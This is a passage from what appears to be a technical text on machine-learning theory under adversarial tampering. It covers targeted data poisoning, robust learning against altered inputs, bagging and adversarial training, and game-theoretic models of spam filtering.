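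Better estimates of the averages would remove one of the weaknesses. Mahloujifar and colleagues point to 2016 work on estimating a distribution from poisoned data, by two groups led by Ilias Diakonikolas and Kevin Lai. These groups' methods keep the error from growing with the number of features, although it still depends on the share of the data the adversary controls.

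## Tampering aimed at a single prediction

Some adversaries care about only one prediction. In the focused attack on SpamBayes, a contractor wanted the filter to block one rival's bid. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who changes a bank's training data so that the bank's model approves his loan. Such an adversary knows the test input before altering the training data, but the learner does not know which input is the target.

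In this game, the adversary can prepare a different tampered sample for each test input. The 2η bound on the excess risk of ERM assumes a single tampered sample for all test inputs, so it does not cover this game.

### A separate sample for each test input

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, gave the game a general definition. It runs as follows:

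1. The learner commits to a training algorithm.
2. Chance draws a training sample S of m examples and a test example (x, y), all from D.
3. The adversary sees both and replaces up to ηm examples of S, which gives the sample S′.
4. The learner trains on S′ and predicts the label of x.

Write h_S for the hypothesis that the learner obtains from the sample S. Without an adversary, its expected loss is

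E over S, E over (x, y), of ℓ(h_S(x), y).

An indiscriminate adversary chooses one S′ to raise the average loss over all test examples:

E over S, max over S′, E over (x, y), of ℓ(h_S′(x), y).

A targeted adversary chooses S′ after the test example is known, so the maximum moves inside the average:

E over S, E over (x, y), max over S′, of ℓ(h_S′(x), y).

Hanneke and colleagues call this last quantity the η-adversarial risk. With the 0–1 loss, it is the probability that some sample within ηm changes of S makes the learner wrong about x. It is never lower than the indiscriminate risk, because an adversary that may choose a new sample for each test example can also choose the same one every time.

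In the threshold example with η = 0.2, relabelling 0.65 and 0.75 as 0 leads ERM to choose t = 0.8, which errs on every input from 0.5 up to 0.8. Relabelling 0.25 and 0.35 as 1 leads it to choose t = 0.2, which errs on every input from 0.2 up to 0.5. An indiscriminate adversary must choose one of these samples for all test inputs, so the risk is 0.3. A targeted adversary sees the test input before choosing, so it can use whichever sample makes ERM misclassify that input. It can therefore cause an error on any input from 0.2 up to 0.8, and the risk is 0.6. These risks hold if ERM breaks ties in favour of the better threshold. If every tie went the adversary's way, the risks would be 0.4 and 0.8.

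### Biasing the sample one example at a time

An adversary can gain from knowing the target even if it cannot choose which examples to change. Mahloujifar and colleagues used a p-tampering attack to make a bad hypothesis more likely, and the same attack works on a single target. Each training example is open to tampering with probability η. The adversary needs only correctly labelled replacements for the open examples and a learner that already sometimes fails on the target.

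Let f(S) be 1 if the learner errs on the target after training on S, and 0 otherwise. Its average over clean samples, μ, is the failure rate before tampering. The adversary tracks f̂ᵢ, the probability that training will end in failure if the first i examples are kept and the rest are drawn from D without tampering. This probability starts at μ and ends at 0 or 1. The adversary estimates it by completing the sample many times with random draws from D, training the learner on each completed sample, and computing the fraction that fail.

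When chance opens example i, the adversary proceeds as follows:

1. It works out what f̂ᵢ would be if it kept the current example.
2. It rejects the example with probability (1 − f̂ᵢ) / (2 − η − (1 − η)f̂ᵢ₋₁), and otherwise keeps it.
3. If it rejects the example, it draws a new one from D and returns to step 1.

An example that raises the estimate is thus more likely to stay. Taking into account the turns on which the adversary can do nothing, the attack multiplies the probability of each possible example by

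(1 − η + ηf̂ᵢ) / (1 − η + ηf̂ᵢ₋₁).

The probability of a whole sample changes by the product of these factors. In this product each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves

(1 − η + ηf(S)) / (1 − η + ημ).

The attack therefore makes every sample that leads to failure more likely by the same factor, 1/(1 − η + ημ). The failure rate rises from μ to μ/(1 − η + ημ), and the gain is

η/(1 + ημ − η) × μ(1 − μ),

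where μ(1 − μ) is the variance of f. If μ is 0.10, the adversary can raise the failure rate to at least 0.122 when η = 0.2 and at least 0.182 when η = 0.5, apart from a small loss for errors in the simulated estimates. Under p-resetting, where the adversary can redraw an example only once, the gain has 1 + ημ in the denominator, and the failure rate reaches only 0.118 and 0.143.

For example, suppose ERM receives ten random inputs with correct labels and always picks the highest of the eleven thresholds 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 that fits them. It errs on the target 0.55 exactly when it picks 0.6 or higher. This requires that no training input lands between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens in 35 per cent of samples. With η = 0.5, the attack raises this share to 52 per cent. An adversary that knew how this learner works would reach 60 per cent by replacing only inputs between 0.5 and 0.6. The general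 attack also rejects some inputs outside that range, because its rule has to work against every learner.

The attack runs in polynomial time if the learner does, but in practice its simulations require a lot of computation. To estimate f̂ᵢ to within 0.01, the procedure of Mahloujifar and colleagues trains the learner about 530,000 times, and the adversary needs a new estimate for every example it considers. This is feasible for a threshold rule but not for a large neural network.

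### Choosing which examples to change

The gains above are moderate because the adversary can act only at random times. An adversary that can read the whole sample and choose up to b examples to replace can raise a failure rate from 1 per cent to 99 per cent by replacing a small share of the data.

This follows from a phenomenon called concentration of measure. When a sample consists of many independent draws, almost every sample is only a few changes away from any set of samples that is not too improbable. Hanneke and colleagues use a version that Michel Talagrand published in 1995. If half of all samples make the learner fail, then with probability at least

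1 − 2 exp(−b²/m),

the adversary can turn a random sample into one of them by changing at most b examples. With m = 10,000, 231 changes are enough to raise the failure rate from 50 to 99 per cent.

The same lemma covers the step from 1 to 50 per cent. Suppose that 1 per cent of samples make the learner fail, and that fewer than half of all samples are within 231 changes of a failing one. The rest, the safe samples, make up more than half, so by Talagrand's lemma more than 99 per cent of all samples are within 231 changes of a safe one. This is a contradiction, because the failing 1 per cent are all further than that from any safe sample. So 231 changes raise the failure rate from 1 to at least 50 per cent, and another 231 raise it to 99 per cent.

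These changes affect 4.6 per cent of the sample. If a random 5 per cent of the examples were open to tampering instead, the biasing attack would raise the failure rate only from 1 to 1.05 per cent. The number of changes needed grows with √m, so in a sample of a million it is about 4,600, or less than half of one per cent. None of the changes requires a false label, because Talagrand's lemma still holds if every replacement is an example that D could have produced. The lemma proves only that a nearby failing sample exists. Omid Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody later studied how to find one efficiently.

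These results concern a single target on which the learner already fails occasionally. Hanneke and colleagues point out that the results do not show what share of test inputs is vulnerable. A good learner trained on plenty of clean data might fail 1 per cent of the time on very few inputs and almost never on the rest. The η-adversarial risk measures the vulnerable share, which depends on how easily small changes in the sample alter the learner's predictions.

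### Prediction stability

A learner is prediction-stable if, for most samples and most test inputs, no permitted change to the sample alters its prediction. Hanneke and colleagues measure the lack of stability by

λ = P(some S′ within ηm changes of S gives h_S′(x) ≠ h_S(x)),

where S and x are random. This definition doesn't mention the true label, so it separates the effect of tampering from ordinary error. The two parts determine the adversarial risk up to a factor of two:

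max(λ, risk without tampering) ≤ η-adversarial risk ≤ λ + risk without tampering.

The upper bound holds because the adversary succeeds only if the learner was already wrong or changes its prediction. The lower bound uses the fact that if two samples give different predictions for x, one of those predictions must be wrong.

Stability alone does not make a rule useful, since a rule that always predicts 0 is perfectly stable. In the threshold example, however, this rule has a targeted risk of 0.5, lower than ERM's 0.6. ERM makes no errors there without tampering, so its targeted risk comes entirely from instability.

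ERM can be unstable because it always switches to the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes, however small the difference. For example, suppose the inputs are divided into 1,000 equally likely cells. One hypothesis predicts 0 everywhere, and for each cell there is another that predicts 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere. This class has VC dimension 1. Suppose also that the true label is 0 everywhere and the learner has a million examples, or about 1,000 per cell. To make ERM wrong about a given input, the adversary relabels just over half of the examples in that input's cell as 1. The hypothesis that predicts 1 there now makes the fewest mistakes, so ERM chooses it. This takes slightly more than 500 changes, so with a budget of 600, or η = 0.0006, the adversary can flip the prediction for practically any input. The targeted risk of ERM is then close to 1, although an indiscriminate adversary with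 the same budget could raise its risk only to about 0.001.

Gao and colleagues found signs of a similar weakness in experiments on real data with nearest-neighbour methods, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network. Methods with high accuracy on clean data, such as convolutional networks, tended to be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. They suggest that complex models fit their training data so closely that an adversary can more easily cause an error on a particular input. Two common forms of regularisation, dropout on the inputs and a penalty on the squared size of the weights, did not help.

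### The optimal rate when a perfect rule exists

Gao and colleagues proved that a learner not restricted to plain ERM can still PAC learn in the realisable case, as long as the adversary's budget is a vanishing share of the sample. For a fixed share η, Hanneke and colleagues showed that the lowest targeted risk any learner can guarantee is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension.

Their learner divides the sample into blocks, trains a separate hypothesis on each and takes a majority vote. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi had already proposed such a scheme as a practical defence. With η = 0.001 and 100,000 examples, the learner forms 700 blocks of about 143 examples each. The adversary can change 100 examples, and therefore at most 100 of the 700 votes. To change the majority, it needs a target that many of the other hypotheses already get wrong.

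The proof shows that such targets are rare. The learner runs the one-inclusion graph algorithm on each block, and this algorithm's expected risk on n clean examples is at most d/(n + 1). The proof applies this guarantee only to the original blocks and counts the vote from every altered block as wrong, so the algorithm's weakness against tampering does not affect the bound. With d = 10, each hypothesis trained on a clean block errs on at most about 7 per cent of inputs. The share of inputs on which a sixth or more of these hypotheses err is then at most six times as large, or 42 per cent. On every other input, fewer than a sixth of the votes are wrong before tampering and the adversary corrupts at most another sixth, so the majority is still right. In general, the risk is at most 42dη.

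Larger blocks train better hypotheses, but there are fewer blocks, so the adversary's changes affect a larger share of the votes.

The lower bound uses d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Of these, d − 1 are rare, with probability η/2 each, and the last has the remaining probability. A rare input appears about ηm/2 times in the sample, and at least half the time it appears no more than ηm times. In that case, if it is the target, the adversary can relabel every copy of it. The learner has to guess, because it could have received the same sample whichever label was true. An indiscriminate adversary would have to divide its budget among the rare inputs, but a targeted adversary can use all of it on the target, which accounts for the factor of d. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the risk is at least dη/32 for the worst distribution, as long as that figure is below 1/100.

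The vote also provides a certificate for each prediction. If 500 hypotheses vote for one label and 200 for the other, an adversary must change at least 150 votes to produce a tie, and each changed vote requires a changed example in a different block. Changing 149 or fewer examples therefore cannot alter the prediction. The certificate guarantees that the prediction is stable against that many changes, but the prediction could still be wrong.

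The majority vote may not belong to the hypothesis class. For linear rules, Hanneke and colleagues give a method that returns a single linear rule, but its guarantee is of order d³η, and they leave open whether this can be improved. The distribution of the inputs matters too. Gao and colleagues studied linear rules through the origin, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in n dimensions, and showed that learning with a single linear rule is possible only if the adversary's budget is a vanishing share of m/√n. In high dimensions most inputs lie close to any given dividing line, so a slight tilt of the line is enough to flip a chosen prediction.

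### Why deterministic learners fail without a perfect rule

In the agnostic case, the learner faces a difficulty even when there is only one possible input. Suppose one hypothesis always predicts 0, the other always predicts 1, and each label is a coin toss that comes up 1 with unknown probability p. The learner sees m tosses and has to predict one more. If it knew p, its lowest possible error rate would be the smaller of p and 1 − p. The adversary sees all the tosses, including the one to be predicted, and may then change ηm of the others.

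Suppose the coin is fair, m is 10,000 and η is 0.01. ERM predicts the more common outcome among the tosses. The number of 1s has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50. The adversary can change that number by 100, which is enough to make ERM mispredict the final toss about 98 per cent of the time, compared with half the time without tampering.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner has such a weak point. The learner must predict 0 on a sample of only 0s, or it would always be wrong about a coin that never shows 1, and for the same reason it must predict 1 on a sample of only 1s. As p increases from 0 to 1, the probability that the learner predicts 1 changes continuously from 0 to 1, so for some coin it is exactly one half. By Talagrand's lemma, almost every sample from that coin is within a small multiple of √m changes of one that leads to 0, and also of one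 that leads to 1. The adversary looks at the final toss and changes the sample so that the learner predicts the opposite. The learner's error rate approaches 1, although one of the two hypotheses is wrong at most half the time.

Deterministic learning can still be useful when the best hypothesis is nearly perfect. If the best hypothesis has risk R*, the method of blocks and voting, with a suitable learner for each block, guarantees a targeted risk of at most a constant times R* + dη. But no deterministic learner can reduce the constant multiplying R* below 2, so the excess risk doesn't go to zero with η.

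### How randomness helps

In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025), Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues showed that randomised learners avoid this failure. In the coin problem, the learner can pick about 1/η tosses at random and predict their majority. With η = 0.01 and 101 tosses, about one of the selected tosses has been changed on average. One toss decides the majority only if the other hundred split evenly, which happens about 8 per cent of the time. The error rate on a fair coin therefore rises from 50 per cent to at most about 58 per cent, rather than to 98 per cent. In general, the excess error is of order √η.

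For a finite class H, they replace the random selection of tosses with a random choice of hypothesis. The learner picks each h with a probability proportional to

exp(−tR̂(h)), where t = √(ln|H|/η).

This form of weighting also kept regret low when a filter's owner combined several experts. Changing ηm examples shifts each empirical risk by at most η, which changes the probability of each hypothesis by a factor of at most exp(2tη), so the probability of predicting 1 for any given input moves by at most 4√(η ln|H|). In exchange, the learner accepts hypotheses whose empirical risk is on average up to √(η ln|H|) above the minimum. A larger t would reduce this excess risk but make the predictions less stable. ERM is the limit as t grows without bound, where the stability guarantee disappears. With 1,000 hypotheses and one example in 100,000 changed, the two terms add up to about 0.04, not including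 the usual sampling error.

If the class is infinite, the learner first draws a small random part of the sample, of order √(d/η) examples, and keeps one hypothesis for each way the class can label them. With d = 10 and η = 0.001, this means 50 examples and up to about 200 billion hypotheses. The logarithm of that number is only 26, so the guarantee still holds. The 50 examples also probably include none that the adversary changed. But a learner could hardly list that many hypotheses in practice. Chornomaz and colleagues deliberately ignore computing time, as do Hanneke and colleagues in their analysis of optimal rates.

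The resulting excess risk is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can do better in general. The coin problem with η = 0.01 shows where the square root comes from. Suppose that without tampering a learner's excess risk is at most √η, or 0.1, for every coin. When p = 0.7, the wrong prediction's risk is 0.4 higher than the right one's, so the learner must predict 1 at least three quarters of the time. When p = 0.3, it must predict 1 at most a quarter of the time. The probability of predicting 1 therefore rises by at least 0.5 between these two coins, and if we divide the interval into 20 steps of 0.02, it must rise by at least 0.025 in one of them. The adversary picks a coin in the middle of that step. By changing about 1 per cent of the tosses, it can make the sample look as if it came from either end of the step, and it chooses the end that makes the correct prediction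 less likely. For a general η, the two coins have p = 1/2 ± 2√η and the steps have length 2η, so there are about 2/√η steps and the rise in one of them is of order √η.

When each of d inputs has its own coin, the adversary can spend its whole budget on the target coin and change a share dη of that coin's tosses, which suggests an excess of √(dη). In the proof, the adversary draws all the biases independently at random so that the learner cannot infer one coin's bias from the others. More data do not remove the problem, because for every learner there is a single distribution on which an adversary can force an excess of this order at infinitely many sample sizes.

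Randomness can protect a learner even when the adversary sees it, depending on how the learner uses it. In the coin problem with 10,000 tosses, an adversary that knew which 101 tosses the learner had selected could change almost all of them. Chornomaz and colleagues instead have the learner calculate the probability q that a random selection of tosses would have a majority of 1s. The learner then draws a number r uniformly between 0 and 1 and predicts 1 if r is at most q. The adversary can move q by only about 0.08, so even if it sees r, it can change the prediction only when r falls within that distance of q. The same construction works for any randomised learner. It relies on the data distribution being fixed before the learner draws r, since an adversary that could choose the distribution afterwards would in effect face a deterministic learner.

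The following table compares the two optimal rates for d = 10 and η = 0.001. The first column gives the targeted risk and the second the targeted excess risk:

| | Realisable case | Agnostic case |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal rate | dη | √(dη), up to logarithms |
| Value without constants | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Proven lower limit for the worst distribution | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| Proven upper limit for the best learner | 0.42 | None below 1 |
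| Can a deterministic learner reach the rate? | Yes | No |

For comparison, an indiscriminate adversary with the same budget can cause an excess risk of about 0.002. The tenfold difference between the two targeted rates is only an order-of-magnitude comparison, because the proven upper and lower bounds are far apart. The upper bound in the agnostic case is 36√(dη) ln(e/(dη)), which for d = 10 falls below 1 only when the adversary changes fewer than about one example in 2.3 million. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to optimise their constants, and they list the gap between their upper and lower bounds as an open problem.

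## Tampering with inputs after training

A spammer who cannot alter a filter's training mail can still reword each new message until it gets through. In this game, the learner trains on m untampered examples. The adversary, which knows the resulting hypothesis, then alters each new input before the learner predicts its label. This is a restricted version of the exploratory game, because the adversary must start from genuine inputs and can change each one only within set limits.

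### Adversarial risk

Let N(x) be the set of inputs that the adversary may put in place of x. For images, N(x) might contain every image whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most a small amount. The correct label is still that of x, so the adversarial risk of a hypothesis is

R_adv(h) = E[max over x′ in N(x) of ℓ(h(x′), y)].

The learner does not know D, so it again replaces the expectation with an average over the sample. Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, define the adversarial empirical risk as

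R̂_adv(h) = (1/m) Σ max over x′ in N(xᵢ) of ℓ(h(x′), yᵢ).

If the adversary cannot change the input, N(x) contains only x, so the maximum is over x alone and the two quantities reduce to the ordinary expected and empirical risk. Robust ERM chooses the hypothesis in H that minimises R̂_adv.

In the threshold example, suppose that the adversary can shift inputs by up to 0.1 in either direction. If the inputs are uniform, every threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 has an adversarial risk of 0.2, so the true boundary is still among the best choices. This changes if inputs are more common on one side. Let their density be 0.5 below the boundary and 1.5 above it. A threshold t now errs on an input below 0.5 if a shift can carry it to t or beyond, and on an input above 0.5 if a shift can carry it below t. The errors therefore cover the inputs from t − 0.1 up to 0.5 and those from 0.5 up to t + 0.1:

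| Threshold | Clean risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

At t = 0.5, the adversary can cause errors on everything from 0.4 to 0.6, which has probability 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.2. At t = 0.4, it can cause errors only between 0.3 and 0.5, where inputs are rarer and the total probability is 0.1. ERM with enough data chooses t = 0.5. Robust ERM chooses t = 0.4, which halves the adversarial risk but gives a clean risk of 0.05.

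No rule can do better than 0.1 here. For each x between 0.3 and 0.5, the inputs x and x + 0.2 have opposite labels, and the adversary can move both to x + 0.1. Whatever the rule predicts there, it is wrong about one of the two. The error adds less to the total when it falls on the side with density 0.5, so the total is at least 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A problem with a perfect rule can therefore stop being realisable once the adversary can alter inputs.

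### What robust ERM can guarantee

For a finite class, the earlier guarantee carries over unchanged. The largest loss the adversary can cause on an example depends only on that example and the hypothesis, so for a fixed hypothesis the m training examples give m independent values between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then apply as before. With 1,000 hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 2,120 examples bring robust ERM within 0.1 of the lowest adversarial risk in the class. That lowest risk may be high, and more data cannot reduce it.

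Infinite classes are harder, because a class with a small VC dimension can produce a very rich set of worst-case losses. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, treat the case in which each input has at most k permitted versions. If the learner looked only at the first version of every input, it would face an ordinary problem with VC dimension at most d, and the same is true of each other version. Combining k such problems through a maximum gives a VC dimension below 2k log₂(3k) × d. A sample of order

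(1/ε²)(d k log k + log(1/δ))

is then enough to bring the adversarial empirical risk of every hypothesis within ε of its adversarial risk.

For thresholds, only the two extreme shifts matter, so k is 2 and adds little to the bound. The bound is useless for images, because k has 375 digits if the adversary may raise or lower each of 784 pixel values by one step or leave it unchanged.

Tu and colleagues bound the adversarial risk without counting the versions of each input. They observe that the adversarial risk of h equals its ordinary risk under a different distribution, produced by moving each input to its most damaging version. This distribution depends on h, so the ordinary theory does not cover it directly. But if no input moves further than r, the new distribution lies within distance r of D, where distance means the least average movement that turns one distribution into the other.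 They therefore bound the worst risk over all distributions within that distance, and their bound becomes the ordinary one when r is 0.

This worst case can be much more severe than the game. In the threshold example, an adversary limited only to an average shift of 0.1 could leave distant inputs alone and move every input within 0.32 of the boundary across it. At t = 0.5, the risk would be 0.63 instead of 0.2.

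Robustness requires little extra data in some hypothesis classes. Tu and colleagues report a 2018 result by Daniel Cullina and co-authors that the adversary does not increase the VC dimension of linear rules. For hypotheses whose score changes gradually with the input, Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024) find in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* that the required sample size has the same order as without an adversary. Their guarantee bounds the adversarial risk by the average of a stricter loss on the sample. An example adds to this average unless its score has the correct sign and is at least twice as large as any change the adversary can cause. The bound is therefore informative only if most training examples are that far from the decision boundary.

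In practice, neural networks trained to resist altered inputs often have a low adversarial empirical risk but a much higher adversarial risk on new data.

### Classes that defeat every proper learner

A proper learner must return a hypothesis from H, as ERM and robust ERM do. An improper learner may return any rule, such as a majority vote. This freedom hardly matters in ordinary PAC learning, since ERM learns every class of finite VC dimension. But Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) showed in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that when inputs are altered, some classes of VC dimension 1 cannot be robustly learned by any proper learner, including robust ERM, even though a hypothesis with zero adversarial risk exists.

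In one simple construction, 3m inputs all have the correct label 1. For every choice of m of these inputs, the hypothesis class H contains a hypothesis that predicts 1 everywhere except at m weak points, one next to each chosen input. Each weak point belongs to a single hypothesis. H has VC dimension 1 because if one hypothesis labels two points 0, no other hypothesis labels either of them 0, so H can't produce all four labellings of any pair. The adversary can move any of the 3m inputs to any weak point next to it, so a hypothesis has an adversarial loss of 1 on its chosen inputs and 0 on the rest.

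Now let the distribution be uniform over 2m of the inputs. The hypothesis whose chosen inputs are the other m has zero adversarial risk. A proper learner must return a hypothesis with m chosen inputs. After m examples, it has seen at most m of the 2m inputs in use. It can avoid those, but at least half of the unseen inputs are in use and it cannot tell which, so on average at least m/2 of its chosen inputs are in use. Each has probability 1/(2m), so the expected adversarial risk is at least 1/4.

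This holds for any m, as long as the class grows with m. It does not contradict the guarantee for finite classes, because the logarithm of the number of hypotheses is about 1.9m, which is too large for a sample of m examples. We can build one class that defeats proper learners at every sample size by combining the constructions for all m and giving each hypothesis its own extra weak points next to the inputs of every other construction.

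An improper learner can succeed here by taking a majority vote of any three different hypotheses, which predicts 1 everywhere because no two hypotheses share a weak point. Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every set of permitted changes. However, their learner could need a sample exponential in d and about mᵈ runs of robust ERM.

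### Bagging

Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, replaced that learner with a much simpler one for the same setting, in which the training data are honest and the adversary changes inputs at use. Bagging is an old technique that trains many hypotheses on random resamples of the data and lets them vote. In Montasser's version, each hypothesis comes from the following steps:

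1. Pick a random number t between m/4 and m − 1.
2. Draw t examples with replacement from the first t in the sample.
3. Run robust ERM on them.

If some hypothesis in H has zero adversarial risk, the majority vote has an adversarial risk of order

(d + log(1/δ))/m

with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample size therefore grows linearly with d, and the number of permitted changes does not appear. The constants in the proof multiply to tens of thousands, so the result describes how fast the risk falls and does not provide usable sample sizes. Without a perfect hypothesis, a more elaborate vote has an excess adversarial risk of order √(d/m), up to logarithmic factors.

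The proof first considers an adversary that fixes one change for each input before the learner trains. Against this adversary, the task is an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most d. Robust ERM makes no mistakes on the altered training inputs because it fits every permitted version of them, so its risk on new altered inputs is small. This holds for any fixed set of changes, including the one that moves each input to the version that the largest number of trained hypotheses misclassify. Hence for most inputs, no single version is misclassified by many hypotheses, and the majority vote is correct. The vote is harder to attack than one hypothesis because the adversary must find a version that half of the hypotheses misclassify.

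The number of votes needed depends on the dual VC dimension d\*, the size of the largest set of hypotheses for which every possible combination of predictions occurs at some input. On the order of d\* votes are enough. For linear rules d\* equals d, but it can be as high as 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1, which is 2,047 for d = 10. Montasser also constructs classes with the highest possible d\* in which any learner that runs robust ERM fewer than d\* times has an adversarial risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however large the sample. With so few runs, there are two points that have opposite correct labels but that each returned hypothesis labels the same way, so no combination of the hypotheses can distinguish them. In ordinary PAC learning, by contrast, three runs of ERM and a vote achieve the optimal rate.

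### Solving the game with ordinary ERM

Robust ERM is itself hard to compute, because each hypothesis must be checked against every permitted change. Attias and colleagues show how a learner that can only run ordinary ERM can nearly solve the zero-sum game on its training sample. They build on a 2015 algorithm by Uriel Feige, Mansour and Robert Schapire. The learner knows the k permitted versions of each input, and the algorithm simulates the adversary with weights:

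1. Give all versions of all training inputs the same weight.
2. Scale the weights so that the versions of each input sum to 1, and run ERM on the weighted versions.
3. Multiply the weight of every version that the new hypothesis gets wrong by 1 + γ, where γ is a small positive number.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds.

For each later input, the learner picks one of the T hypotheses at random. Suppose an input has three versions and each of three hypotheses errs on a different one. Each hypothesis alone then has an adversarial loss of 1. The algorithm first runs ERM with equal weights on the versions, which returns one of the three hypotheses. The version that hypothesis gets wrong gains weight, so ERM returns a different hypothesis in the next round, and over time it returns each about equally often. Picking among them at random has an adversarial loss of 1/3, as long as the adversary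 does not see which one is picked. A majority vote of the three would make no errors.

In the general case, let v be the value of the game on the sample, the lowest adversarial empirical risk that a random choice of hypotheses can reach. In each round, ERM gives the best reply to the current weights, so its weighted error is at most v. The weights follow a low-regret rule of the kind that the spam filter's owner used to combine experts, so after enough rounds the best fixed choice of versions would have caused an average error at most ε higher than the weights did. The adversarial empirical risk of a random choice among the hypotheses ERM returned is therefore at most v + ε.

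The guarantee is proven for 4m ln(k)/ε² rounds. With m = 1,000 examples, k = 3 versions and ε = 0.1, that is about 440,000 runs of ERM, which is practical for simple rules but not for large neural networks.

### Adversarial training of neural networks

Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2013, when they found that changes too small for people to notice can make a neural network misclassify an image. A linear rule shows why small changes can add up. If the adversary may change each feature by up to r, it does best by shifting every feature by r against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score of the correct label by r times the sum of the absolute weights. With 784 pixels and an average absolute weight of 0.1, changing each pixel by 0.1 in this way lowers the score by about 7.8.

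Ian Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same calculation to neural networks by treating the loss as linear near each input, then trained the network on the altered images. In 2018 Aleksander Mądry and colleagues described this adversarial training as robust ERM and replaced the single step with several smaller ones. These steps may miss the most damaging change, so the learner can underestimate the adversarial empirical risk.

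On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, their network classified 46 per cent of attacked test images correctly. By 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 74 per cent, and they predicted that accuracy would level off near 90 per cent even with larger models and more data. They estimated that people would reach a similar limit, because some of the permitted changes make an image look like a different object.

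### Adversaries with aims of their own

All these methods assume that the adversary wants to maximise the learner's loss. But a spammer wants their messages to be read, and has no interest in making the filter block other people's mail. Disguising an advertisement also has drawbacks for the spammer.

Suppose that label 1 in the last threshold example means spam, and that only the spammers can shift their inputs. They gain the share of all mail that is spam and passes the filter, and they pay 0.05 if they shift all their messages down by 0.1. The first number in each cell is the learner's risk and the second is the spammers' net gain:

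| | No disguise | Disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.15, 0.10 |
| Threshold 0.4 | 0.05, 0 | 0.05, −0.05 |

If both players move at the same time, no cell is a Nash equilibrium. At a threshold of 0.5, the spammers prefer to disguise their messages. The learner then prefers a threshold of 0.4, where the disguise no longer works, so the spammers stop using it and the learner returns to 0.5.

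Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, look for conditions that rule out such cycles. In their game the learner chooses the weights w of a linear score f(x) = w·x, and a positive score means spam. At the same time the adversary chooses how the data will change. The model represents this choice by an altered version x′ᵢ of each training input, which stands for what similar messages will look like in future. The learner's cost is

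Σ cᵢ ℓ(f(x′ᵢ), yᵢ) + λ_L Ω_L(w),

and the adversary's cost is

Σ aᵢ ℓ_A(f(x′ᵢ), yᵢ) + λ_A Ω_A(x, x′).

The positive numbers cᵢ and aᵢ set how much each message matters to each player. Ω_L penalises large weights, as in regularised ERM, and Ω_A penalises the adversary for changing the data. In the version called Nash logistic regression, the learner uses log loss. The adversary's loss is ln(1 + exp(f(x′ᵢ))), which is high whenever a message gets a high spam score, whether or not it is spam. Ω_A is half the average squared distance between the original and altered inputs.

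With equal importance for all messages, setting the derivative of the adversary's cost to zero gives its best reply:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ − s w/λ_A, where s = 1/(1 + exp(−f(x′ᵢ))).

The factor s lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 for messages that still look like spam and close to 0 for messages that look harmless. The adversary therefore moves spam against the filter's weights and leaves most legitimate mail nearly unchanged. Brückner and colleagues found this pattern in mail from an e-mail provider. At their model's equilibrium, an average spam message gained about 23 words and lost 31, while a legitimate message gained and lost only about one each.

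### When the equilibrium is unique

An equilibrium exists if both losses are convex and twice differentiable, both penalties curve upwards everywhere, and both players choose from bounded, convex sets. The threshold game fails this test because its players choose from a few separate options. Existence is not enough, however. If there are two equilibria and each player follows a different one, both can end up with arbitrarily high costs. Brückner and colleagues prove that there is only one if three further conditions hold:

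- The two losses have the same curvature at every score.
- The product of λ_L and λ_A is large enough. For Nash logistic regression with equal importance for all messages, a product of at least 1 suffices.
- Either each message matters equally to both players, or the cost of changing one message does not depend on the changes to others.

To meet the condition on the product, a learner must regularise more strongly if the adversary can change the data easily. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When the product was a quarter of the required value, runs from different starting points still reached the same equilibrium. At an eighth or a sixteenth, some runs failed to converge or headed for different equilibria.

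### Results on spam

The experiments used four mail collections, with 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages for training. The first test was partly artificial, because the adversary's equilibrium strategy generated the tampering. The scores are F-measures, which combine the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags. A perfect filter scores 1:

| Mail collection | Ordinary filter, no tampering | Nash filter, no tampering | Ordinary filter, tampering | Nash filter, tampering |
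|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

Both filters are logistic regressions, and the ordinary one is regularised ERM. On the provider's mail, the Nash filter does 3.3 points worse than the ordinary one if nobody tampers and only 1.3 points better if the adversary does. By these figures, the Nash filter would be the better choice only if the owner thought tampering was more than about 70 per cent likely.

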